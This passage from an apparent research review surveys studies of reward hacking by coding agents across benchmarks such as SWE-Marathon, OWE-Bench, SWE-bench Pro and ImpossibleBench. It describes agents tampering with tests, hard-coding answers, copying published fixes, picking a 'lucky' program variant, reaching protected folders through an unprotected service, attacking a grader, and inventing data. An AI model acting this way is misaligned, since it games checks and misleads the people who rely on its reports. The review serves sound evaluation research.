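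GPT-5.5 also used far fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) in Terminus 2, with a median of 0.4 million per run against 4.8 million in Codex. Exploit attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. Frequent exploitation may therefore have shortened the Terminus 2 runs, or the scaffold may have led the model to give up on honest work sooner. The published figures fit both explanations.

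The share of failures due to exploitation varies as much between tasks as between models. Exploitation accounts for 25 of 61 failures on a task involving a tool for analysing Java code, and none of 61 on a task to match up two biological networks. In the Java task, agents have to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program, which gives them answers to copy. *SWE-Marathon* finds that exploit attempts are concentrated in tasks of this kind.

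Exploits began differently in two runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent about 25 steps on the Kubernetes rewrite, decided that doing it honestly wasn't feasible, and planned to tamper with the tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did a lot of honest work on an interpreter before it began encoding the answers to visible tests, at around step 1,505. Its long honest effort looks more like search within a run, though neither record rules out a habit from training.

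### Repetition in long runs

Runs in the same benchmark also show a lot of aimless behaviour. In one Terminus 2 run, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Among Claude Code runs, the pass rate falls from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest streak of identical calls grows. Harder tasks may cause both the streaks and the failures, so this doesn't show that repetition makes runs fail.

In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls exactly repeat an earlier call from the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Many repeats are reasonable, such as running the tests again after an edit. Clearly wasteful calls, such as rereading a file or making an edit that changes nothing, make up 6% to 18% of tool calls, depending on the scaffold. Seven of the 13 combinations use Terminus 2, so its even share of the 83 timeouts that the paper audited would be about 45, but it produced 63.

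Runs that used more tokens were no more successful. When *SWE-Marathon* ranked the runs within each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. Like the web agents that clicked buttons that did nothing, many of these agents kept trying actions that had already failed to help.

### Thirty-eight attempts in 2,912 runs

Cole and colleagues, at the data company Mercor, gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 engineering tasks. Agents design an aircraft, speed up a database or train a small language model, with 4 to 18 hours per task. There is no pass mark. If $r$ is the raw reward, $b$ the reward of the starting solution and $c$ an estimate of what is attainable, the score is

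$$\max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

so any honest improvement that holds up on the hidden cases earns something. The final grading takes place on a separate machine, which collects only the files that the task asks for.

Models read every run, and people checked each suspected exploit. An attempt counted only if the agent carried out the action and its commands showed the purpose. Attempts the agent later reverted still counted. The reviewers didn't require the agent to state its intention, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models.

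| Type of attempt | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Returning public example parts instead of reconstructing new ones from drawings | 10 | Six earned some reward |
| Hard-coding fast routes for public test functions | 7 | All failed hidden checks |
| Presenting unchanged starting code as new work | 4 | All scored zero |
| Storing working memory outside the permitted area | 2 | Both earned some reward |
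| Others, including tampering with the grader and searching for hidden answers | 15 | All scored zero |

The eight rewarded attempts added at most 0.13 percentage points to any model's average, and Cole and colleagues reset those scores to zero. They consider the ten copied examples the least clear-cut, and the rate of attempts without those ten is 1.0%.

Three models made 30 of the 38 attempts: Google's Gemini 4 Argon (11), Inkling (10) and Beam 1.0 (9). The other 11 models made eight attempts in 2,288 runs (0.35%). Low ability alone doesn't explain this difference. Inkling and Beam have the two lowest scores on the benchmark, but Argon ranks eighth of the 14, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weak model, made no attempts.

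Without a pass mark, exploitation's share of failures depends on how failure is defined. The share would be small under most definitions. If half of the runs counted as failures and included all 38 exploitation attempts, those attempts would make up 2.6% of failures.

### Overfitting without intent

The agents rarely attempted exploits, but their work was still worse than it looked to them. Cole and colleagues scored the final work on both the cases agents could use during development and hidden cases. Across the 21 tasks where this was possible, scores on the provided cases were 17.6 points higher on average.

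Some of this gap is probably *overfitting*, meaning that the work fits the particular cases used to develop it. This can happen without the agent intending to game the score. Suppose a change has a measured gain of $g + \varepsilon$, where $g$ carries over to new cases and $\varepsilon$ is specific to the development cases. An agent that keeps the changes that look best favours a high $\varepsilon$ as well as a high $g$. If it tries 20 changes with $g = 0$, and $\varepsilon$ varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them will look about 1.9 points better on average.

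Overfitting doesn't account for all of the 17.6-point average gap, though. On two tasks, the hidden data deliberately come from different machines or different regions of the world, and the gaps are 67 and 70 points. Without those two tasks, the average falls to 12.3 points. Hidden cases can also be harder. Cole and colleagues compared agents' designs for concrete buildings with the best-known designs and traced about half of the agents' excess gap to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

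Tasks whose provided and hidden cases come from the same distribution are a better test. Five of the nine such tasks have gaps of at most 3.1 points, but the gap is 25.1 points for making the MicroPython interpreter faster and 54.3 points for compressing a record of database changes. On the database task, Claude Opus 5.5 simply checked its work poorly, testing only patterns that its rules already handled and stopping with about an hour left.

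The agents' predictions also suggest that they hadn't noticed the problem. When each model read the log of its run and forecast its hidden score, the forecasts were 21 points too high on average, and the models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. Argon, which had the largest gap (35 points), also overestimated its hidden scores by the most (40 points). A model that had knowingly tailored its work to the provided cases should have predicted a larger gap, unless it was unwilling to admit it. The forecasts came after the run, so they are indirect evidence of what the agents believed while working.

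In one experiment, telling agents to validate every change didn't improve their scores either. All the agents had an extra hour to improve finished work, and half of the runs included the instruction. Agents given the instruction resubmitted their original work unchanged more often. In 80 of the 92 runs that ended worse than they began, the score on the provided cases had stayed the same or risen.

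*SpecBench* (2026), another benchmark of long coding tasks, calls a gap of this kind "reward hacking". Its largest gap is 21 points on tasks whose reference solution has under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with over 25,000. Less capable models have larger gaps, which suggests that the gap doesn't mainly measure skill at gaming tests. By SpecBench's definition, all 14 models in OWE-Bench hacked the reward, although the audit found no exploit attempts by one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

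The MicroPython task shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from an exploit. Argon wrote fast routes for particular public functions in seven runs, and the audit counted all seven as exploit attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs instead of the interpreter as a whole, which Cole and colleagues describe as a failure to test on other programs. The commands may justify treating the two differently, but both agents improved the measured cases and neglected the general job of speeding up the interpreter.

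In software tasks, 134 of 896 runs passed every development check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads. That is more than three times the number of exploit attempts in the whole benchmark, so most of these runs failed without a counted exploit attempt.

### More time, higher scores

Cole and colleagues also ran six models with shorter time limits. The table gives average scores across all 26 tasks, as percentages, for four of the limits tested:

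| Model | 1/128 of the full limit | 1/16 | 1/4 | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 11.8 |

Every model's score on the hidden cases rose each time the limit doubled, so the agents were finding real improvements. Their search within a run is much more productive than the loops on *SWE-Marathon* would suggest. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also scored 5.7 points higher with one full-length run than when they submitted whichever of two half-length runs scored better on the provided cases.

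The two GPT models worked almost to the end of every time limit. Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of the allowed time and Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%, whether the limit was a few minutes or many hours.

The stated time limit can affect a run that never reaches it. Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design when told it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the shorter limit, it often stopped after about an hour. It used all 12 of its test flights in every run and submitted soon afterwards. GLM-5.3 worked for the same amount of time and scored the same whether it had eight hours or 16.

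Opus 5.5 behaved more like someone planning work to fit a deadline than an agent trying to get the highest possible score. A score-maximizing agent would be expected to use the spare hours, or at least to spread its test flights over the time available. Stopping after the last flight was defensible, because further changes would have been hard to validate, but Opus 5.5 didn't have to hurry through the flights.

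The exploit counts cover only runs at the full time limit, so they don't show whether agents attempt more exploits when they have more time.

### Four judges, one set of runs

Incident-Arena tests whether agents can repair software that is already running. Fu and colleagues put faults into live copies of three applications and gave each agent an hour to find and fix them. The verifier checks whether the service recovers under continuing traffic, whether the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and whether the agent made only permitted changes. The 3,000 runs covered ten models at several levels of reasoning effort.

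The paper sorts 1,948 failures by the first rule each one meets. Its pass counts imply 1,861 failures, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. The shares below combine its figures for the ten models.

| First rule met | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The repair didn't last | 26.5% |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 23.9% |
| The agent changed something outside the permitted list | 21.9% |
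| The agent never declared that it had finished | 16.3% |
| The original fault or its damage remained | 8.7% |
| Other | 2.6% |

In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs still failed. About half of the 672 failed only because the system hadn't recovered when the agent stopped. In nearly all the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, often by making more changes after the correct fix.

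The classes don't include exploitation, which Fu and colleagues assessed separately with *SWE-Marathon*'s suspicion scores. A run reaches the higher tier only if the agent followed a strategy for passing the checks instead of making the intended repair. One of their examples is deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting fix. An honest repair that didn't last, the largest class in the table, would produce the same visible result, so the judge has to infer the agent's purpose from the rest of the run.

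The judges disagreed widely. All four scored 2,272 of the runs:

| Judge | Runs flagged at all | Runs in the higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by kappa, ranges from 0.12 to 0.67. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a kappa of only 0.20 but ranked the runs similarly by how suspicious they were (a rank correlation of 0.85). Much of their disagreement was about how suspicious a run had to be to count as hacking. Nearly all of the other 728 runs are missing because at least one judge refused to score them. If refusals were more common for runs that looked like hacking, these figures understate how common hacking was.

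The verifier's developers also ran a small test that helps to separate confusion from fabricated success. They altered one task so that the fault returned about once a second, making a lasting repair impossible, and asked agents whether they had fixed it. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent wrongly said yes. Each time, a test had already succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned, so the agent was overconfident but had evidence for its report.

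In a much more serious case during development, Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that ran the grader and got its own code to run there. The task's instructions had omitted required submission criteria, and Fu and colleagues attribute the attack to the poorly built environment. The episode also shows that the model could carry out a complex exploit when the task gave it no clear way to finish.

### What could explain a tenfold difference

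The two benchmarks use different thresholds for suspicion, which explains some of the difference between their headline rates. But even if we count only submitted bypasses on SWE-Marathon, its rate is almost eight times that of OWE-Bench. Cole and colleagues left out 11 borderline cases, but including them would raise their rate only to 1.7%. The choice of judge could matter more, since switching judges alone changed the share of flagged runs more than fourfold on Incident-Arena. Nobody has applied the same judge and the same rule to both SWE-Marathon and OWE-Bench.

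The difference is still about tenfold without the two models that made the most attempts on each benchmark (7.4% for *SWE-Marathon* and 0.7% for OWE-Bench), so a few unusual models don't account for it.

Newer models might attempt fewer exploits in general. GPT-5.5 attempted exploits in 57 of 200 runs on *SWE-Marathon*, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol together made at most three attempts in 416 runs on OWE-Bench, according to the published counts. Incident-Arena, which uses *SWE-Marathon*'s tiers and shares five models with OWE-Bench, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, offers some support. Even its harshest judge put only 3.2% of runs in the higher tier, compared with 10.2% on *SWE-Marathon*. But its tasks are also much shorter and give agents narrower permissions, which could explain the lower rate.

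Task design is at least as plausible an explanation. Suppose an agent expects to pass an all-or-nothing task honestly with probability $p$, and by an exploit with probability $q$. If it considers only the score, it will prefer the exploit whenever $q > p$. For a rewrite of Kubernetes that must pass about 3,600 tests, $p$ is close to zero, so even an exploit that will probably fail looks better than honest work. When partial improvements earn partial credit, as on OWE-Bench, honest work usually earns something, and the exploit needs a higher expected score to be preferred. An agent wouldn't need to optimize very hard to respond to this difference.

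One result in *SWE-Marathon* fits this explanation. A task to port and speed up a robotics model gives graded credit for speed once the output is correct, and only one of its 50 failures was an exploit. On a GPU task with a fixed speed threshold, 12 of 50 failures were exploits. Two tasks can't establish the cause, and the network-matching task had no exploits despite its fixed thresholds.

Visible feedback is a weaker explanation, because both benchmarks provide it. Most *SWE-Marathon* tasks include tests that agents can run freely, and OWE-Bench supplies development cases. The location of the final check may matter more. Every exploit identified on *SWE-Marathon* targeted something on the agent's machine, including test files and build tools. On OWE-Bench, changing the checking tools on the agent's machine doesn't affect the grade, although agents could still try.

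The prompts also differ. *SWE-Marathon* doesn't tell agents their time limit, whereas OWE-Bench does, and an agent that doesn't know how long it has may abandon honest work too early. Neither study varied what the instructions say about cheating, so the effect of a clear prohibition can't be determined from them. The benchmarks also have no model version in common, so their results can't separate the effect of newer models from that of different tasks.

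## Audits of passing runs

GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 104 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Scale AI examined, but when Scale AI's judges read the passing runs, they found deliberate exploitation on 71 of the tasks (68%). Because the verifier accepts a run when an exploit succeeds, an analysis limited to failed runs will miss successful exploits.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. If 2% of passing runs are exploits, a reviewer who reads 30 passing runs at random has a 55% chance of finding no exploits.

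### How Scale AI judged the passes

Scale AI's *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* covers 3,810 passing runs in 29 cohorts. A cohort is one model's runs on one benchmark. Model judges read every passing run, including those the scanning software had not flagged, and treated each as legitimate unless they found evidence that it wasn't.

If the first judge called a pass legitimate, the second judge looked for a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first judge called it unearned, the second saw the verdict and the reasons for it, and tested whether the evidence held up. The check on unearned verdicts is probably weaker, because a judge who has just read a case against the agent may be inclined to accept it.

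The human validation can't show how often the judges mistake a legitimate pass for an illegitimate one. The two authors reviewed 39 runs and agreed on whether a pass was earned only slightly more often than chance would predict. They agreed that a pass was legitimate in only one run, while the judges found about 90% of passes legitimate across the whole study.

### Rates by model and benchmark

SWE-bench Pro had by far the highest violation rates. In the table, a task counts as a violation if any of the model's passing attempts met Scale AI's criteria for mechanism, intent and relevance to the grade.

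| Model | Attempts per task | Passed tasks compared | Confirmed violations | 95% interval | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 49 | 24.5% | 15–38% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 49 | 73.5% | 60–84% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 36 | 11.1% | 4–25% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 1.9% | 1–7% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 68.3% | 59–76% | 1.9% |
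| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 96 | 0.0% | 0–4% | 4.2% |

Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, so Opus 4.7 had more chances to commit a violation. With equal attempts, the increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 would probably have been larger. For OpenAI's models, the increase is smaller if we count all unearned passes. The judges found 29 of GPT-5.1 Codex's passes unearned but lacked the evidence to call them exploitation. With these included, the rate rose from 30% to 70%.

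The sample isn't typical of the benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex passed every task in the sample, while the much newer Opus 4.8 passes only 87% of the full public set. The sampled tasks must have been unusually easy for OpenAI's models to pass, by whatever means.

Rates on the other four benchmarks were far lower:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Lowest and highest violation rate | Model with the highest rate |
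|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs at a command line | 0% to 12.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Agents' Last Exam | Specialist work, such as modelling a robot | 4.2% to 12.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SWE Atlas TW | Writing software tests | 0% to 10.0% | Fable 5 |
| MCP Atlas | Using tools on real servers | 0% to 3.8% | GPT-5.5 |

The judges confirmed violations in 138 of 458 passes on SWE-bench Pro (30%) and 58 of 2,933 on the other benchmarks (2.0%). These figures count each combination of model and task once and include tasks that only some models passed. Each SWE-bench Pro task is real work that a project's developers have already done, and the agent could often access their solution, which is probably the main reason for the higher rate.

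### Why the newest models' rates fell

Fable 5.1 committed violations on four of 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. Scale AI declines to attribute the fall to better alignment, that is, to the newer models being more inclined to do what their developers intend.

One reason not to attribute the fall to the models is that the cohorts ran in different environments. The setup of a run determines whether an agent can read a repository's later history or use the internet, and Scale AI analysed the runs as it found them. Most of the fall is in the unauthorized use of reference solutions or hidden test answers. The judges' count for this category fell from 33 for Fable 5 to seven for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to one for GPT-6 Astra. Blocking access to the solutions could produce the same fall without any change in the models.

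The newest models also pass fewer tasks, and the ones they fail drop out of the comparison, but this explains little of the fall in violation rate. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and Fable 5 had passed 12 of those 13 through a violation. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was still 66.7%, about seven points below its rate on all 49.

The difference in environments is harder to dismiss. Running Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the same environment, with the solutions reachable to both, would test its effect directly. GPT-6 Astra also made few exploit attempts on OWE-Bench, which is consistent with a real change in the model, but that benchmark has no published fix to copy.

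### Copying an existing solution

Copying a published fix is an easy exploit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists three ways agents do this in software repair: fetching the patch itself, looking up the fix in outside sources such as issue trackers, or reconstructing it from the repository's history. On SWE-bench Pro, even the task's identifier contains the reference number of the official fix, according to *Ouroboros* (2026).

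Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). An auditing agent read each task and run without knowing whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the repository's history. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

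Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the rate for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The rate for the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

We can use these figures to estimate how often Opus 4.8 needed the copied fix. Passes with a retrieved fix made up 63% of 87.1%, or about 55% of all runs. But sealing the environment lowered the pass rate by only 14 points. So in roughly three-quarters of the cases where Opus copied a fix and passed, it could apparently have passed without access to the fix. (It may have remembered some fixes from training, and the blocked internet access may also have cost it some honest passes.)

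Scale AI's data also suggest that agents don't copy only as a last resort. GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 104 tasks in its sample, and the judges found 73 of those passes legitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations on 71 of the same 104 tasks, so on at least 40 tasks it used an exploit where the older model had, according to the judges, done the work. Copying may be a habit from training, or the agent may take the quickest route it finds.

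Scale AI also repaired a few tasks and ran them again. In one, from the automation tool Ansible, an agent had copied the official fix from the repository's history. With that history removed, agents passed honestly in new runs. Another task asked for a digital description of an industrial robot, and three models had found one online. Without internet access, only one of nine new attempts passed, so the agents probably couldn't usually have written the description themselves.

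After Scale AI blocked access to the history in a third task, the agent still found the protected material in one of seven new attempts, in a forgotten copy elsewhere. This took little ingenuity, but the agent did have to look beyond the usual place.

Copying can also mislead people who compare agents. *Ouroboros* compared two scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro and found that both had accessed reference solutions. When it excluded every task on which either scaffold had done so, the ranking reversed.

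### Effort and training

Jain's results suggest that agents copy more when they work harder. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when Cursor sealed the environment on another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
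| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | Not reported |

The losses tend to be larger at the highest settings, though the pattern is uneven and differences of a point or two may be noise. An agent that reasons for longer has more chances to come across a clue. In one run on jq, a data-processing tool, the agent tried to reproduce a reported bug but couldn't, because the installed version was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards looking for the fix.

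Prompts matter too. Jain notes that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

Training can teach a model to use a discovery like this repeatedly. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a reinforcement-learning run in which the company's Laguna M.1 model gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, reaching about 64%. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way, and the company traced the gain to solutions in the repositories' history.

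### Exploits that took real search

Some agents worked much harder for an exploit. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program that beats other programs in simulated battles. Scale AI's record shows the following steps:

1. The agent read the simulator's source code and found that a checksum of the competing programs determined the random numbers in each battle.
2. It made a series of versions of its program that differed only in a value with no effect on how the program fights. Changing the value changed the checksum, and so the luck.
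3. It tested each version against an opponent. In the results that Scale AI quotes, the number of wins apparently ranged from 23 to 40 out of 100.
4. It submitted the luckiest version.

This is the same selection on noise that can cause overfitting on OWE-Bench, but here the agent knew that the change did nothing useful.

A run can involve a lot of search without judges calling it exploitation. GPT-5.5 had to write a program that reproduces an image. It measured where its output differed from the target and added a special case for part of one row of pixels, which raised the similarity score from 0.988 to 0.994, above the pass mark of 0.99. The judges called this pass unearned but found too little evidence of a violation.

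Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) collected more elaborate cases in *BenchShield*. In one, an agent had to generate walking, jumping and running movements for a simulated robot. The agent's program was also meant to change the robot's description during grading, cutting the robot's mass to almost nothing so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent later revised the code so that it would find the right file to tamper with.

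In another case, an agent working on a strategy-game problem couldn't write to the protected folder for answers. It explored its environment, found an unprotected service that manages the container, and used that service to put its answer in the folder. The verifier rejected the answer and the run scored zero.

Such cases seem rare where a copyable answer is available. GPT-5.6 Sol had 86 tasks with violations across four benchmarks, and Scale AI's judges assigned its runs the category for reference solutions and hidden answers 84 times. The totals aren't directly comparable, because a run can have several categories, but most of Sol's exploits involved using an existing answer.

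### What BenchShield's 69% measures

Zheng and colleagues found exploitation in 314 of 456 runs (69%), including attempts that earned nothing. Because of how they selected the runs, this percentage doesn't measure how often agents exploit, although they describe it as confirming the scale of the problem.

The 456 runs came from more than 31,000 public ones. Contributors proposed a label for each run, and three annotators then reviewed it. Zheng and colleagues kept only runs with complete records and included both deliberately elicited exploits and ones that arose naturally.

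| Source | Runs in the collection | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 383 | 252 |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 48 |
| ClawsBench | 18 | 14 |

The Terminal-Bench 3 runs came from the maintainers' checks on new tasks. The Terminal-Bench team says its review of each task includes runs by a "cheating agent", so some of the 252 exploits probably came from agents that were supposed to cheat. The other two benchmarks had 62 labeled exploits in a pool of 31,482 runs. That gives a minimum rate of 0.2%, but the real rate could be much higher because the annotators labeled only part of the pool.

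The collection is more useful for showing how exploits unfold. The 314 runs contain 419 separate exploits, and 80 runs contain more than one. In the most common combination, the agent first gains control of something the verifier relies on, then uses it to influence the source of the reward.

Agents usually did some legitimate work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. This resembles the C compiler run on SWE-Marathon, in which the agent got stuck and then turned to the tests.

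But the late timing doesn't show that agents exploit because they are stuck. If an agent stops soon after a successful exploit, that success will be near the end of its run even if the agent was looking for an exploit from the beginning. In many runs, reconnaissance started early. Elicited exploits may also occur at different points in a run than natural ones.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model could recognize exploitation from the task, the agent's transcript and the final result. The model was right only 36% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The test used only 40 runs, but it gives reason for caution about audits that rely on transcripts. Copying a fix is easier to detect, since the transcript shows both the lookup and the matching patch. Tampering may depend on events inside the verifier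 that the transcript doesn't record.

### Unearned passes without intent

Across all its cohorts, Scale AI's study found 196 confirmed violations and 117 unearned passes without enough evidence of exploitation. Outside SWE-bench Pro, the unconfirmed cases outnumbered the confirmed violations by 82 to 58.

Many of the labels for this group would also fit in a taxonomy of failures. They include stopping early, contradicting an earlier value, doing only part of the task and choosing one reading of an ambiguous instruction without checking. A run can contain the same mistakes as a failed one and still pass if the verifier doesn't test for them.

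In a WebArena task about how long a route takes, an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and the benchmark marked it correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* uses the case to show how unreliable such checks can be. Nothing about the answer suggests that the agent was trying to fool the checker.

Intent is less clear when an agent makes something up. In an MCP Atlas run, the agent received only the opening words of a web page, but it claimed that the article confirmed an artwork's place on a list and said it had verified everything. The judges suspected fabrication but didn't call it a violation, because they couldn't show that the run had passed because of the false claims. In another run, after a weather service returned an error, Fable 5 invented three temperatures, attributed them to official records and used one in its graded answer. The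 judges counted this as a violation.

The second agent did deceive its user, but it may not have been aiming for a high score. It might have invented the temperatures in ordinary use too, with nobody grading it. Scale AI's violation label also covers ignoring a warning and then claiming success, so some of its confirmed violations are closer to careless or dishonest reporting than to pursuit of the score. Such cases make little difference on SWE-bench Pro, where most violations are copying, but they could make up much of the low violation rate on MCP Atlas.

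An agent can also earn a pass despite a weak process, as when it wanders for 50 steps and then fixes the bug. *AgentLens* (2026) studies such "lucky passes" by comparing each run with several successful solutions to the same task.

### Cheating by the scaffold

The agent may also get answers from its scaffold, the software around the model. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore separates cheating by the scaffold from cheating by the model. If a developer puts the answers into the scaffold, the model can pass without looking for an exploit or detecting that it has been given one.

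The Terminal-Bench team, which found several cases on its public leaderboard, makes a similar distinction. It uses "cheating" for when a submitter alters the benchmark or gives an agent information about specific tasks, and "reward hacking" for when a model exploits a loophole.

- OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions stored in its program. The team removed it from the leaderboard, and the company apologized publicly.
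- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests while setting up the agent. QuantFlow said this was an accident left over from its internal testing software. The team removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent starts by writing itself an instruction file. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The team changed the scores of those runs to zero.

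The first two cases are evidence about the developers or their software, not about how hard the model optimizes. The ForgeCode case is more mixed, because the scaffold called for the file but the agent downloaded the solution.

Scaffolds may account for many known examples of cheating. Harbor's *rewardhackbench*, a set of 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench 2 runs, contains 469 examples of cheating by the scaffold and 373 of reward hacking on the task. The other 158 runs are clean or contain refusals. The set is meant for testing model judges, so these numbers don't show how often agents cheat. But an audit that blamed the model for every illegitimate pass in the set would more than double the number of exploits attributed to models.

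## Experiments that control the opportunity to exploit

An observed rate of exploitation depends on how many tasks offer an exploit that the agent could find, and on how often the agent takes one. If $o$ is the share of tasks with an exploit within reach, and $t$ is the share of those tasks on which the agent uses it, the observed rate is

$$r = o \times t$$

An exploitation rate of 5% could come from an agent that can exploit 10% of its tasks and does so half the time, or from one that can exploit every task and does so one time in twenty. To separate these cases, some researchers fix the opportunity by making honest success impossible or by placing a shortcut next to an honest route. Others measure the opportunity, $o$, by telling agents to exploit.

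### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both answers from the same call. An agent that follows the specification fails both versions, so any agent that passes has violated the specification.

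The benchmark uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Agents could read and edit the tests and got feedback on up to ten submissions. They were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 passed 49%. All eight models in the study date from 2025.

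Some of the one-off passes could be due to confusion. In one task, the agent had to make the web framework Django use a new setting name, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

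Passes on the conflicting version are harder to explain as mistakes. GPT-5 created a value that compares as equal to any string, so two contradictory checks both succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted how often the test called a function and returned a different answer the second time. But the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got more than 79% of their passes on this version by editing the tests. Those edits broke an explicit instruction, although a developer would often want a faulty test corrected.

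Agents also exploited the tasks partly because they could not end a run early. In the main experiment, they had to complete a fixed number of turns. When they could stop by asking for human help, GPT-5's exploitation rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. An agent that cared only about its score would have ignored the option, because asking for help guarantees a fail. GPT-5 and o3 usually took it, so their exploitation in the main experiment is weak evidence of a strong drive to score.

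### Shortcuts next to an honest route

*ImpossibleBench* can't show what agents do when they could succeed honestly. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents small machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, the agent predicts a number $y$ from 50 features $x$:

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Each sample belongs to an entity $e$, such as a user or a device, and each entity has its own offset $b_e$. The features carry no information about the offset, but the same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can recover the offset by averaging an entity's training values. This lowers the error on the public test set but doesn't help on a hidden test set with new entities.

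In another task, public test samples have near-duplicates in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent can't expect to beat 50%. Two model judges read each of about 1,260 runs, and 57.1% of their judgments found reward hacking. The rates range from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of 178 runs.

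The 57.1% figure uses a very broad definition, which includes submissions that reached a misleading score through ordinary optimization, even if their code is clean. In half of the runs, the instructions didn't warn about shortcuts. They asked for the lowest error and ruled out using the test labels, but didn't say that the solution had to work for new entities. Averaging by entity is a standard technique, and a competent analyst might have used it in good faith.

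Prasad and colleagues also report that most agents recognized what they were doing. Among the runs that both judges had called reward hacking, another judge found signs of awareness in at least 88% for six of the seven agents. But "awareness" includes describing the shortcut as a successful method. DeepSeek V4 Pro did that in 77.9% of these runs and questioned the method's validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%, which is better evidence that it knew the score was misleading.

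The count also misses some exploitation. On the coin-flip task, agents often used the forbidden test labels to choose between models. Under their instructions, judges were to count this only if the final submission contained the leak, and they found reward hacking in only 16.3% of judgments on that task.

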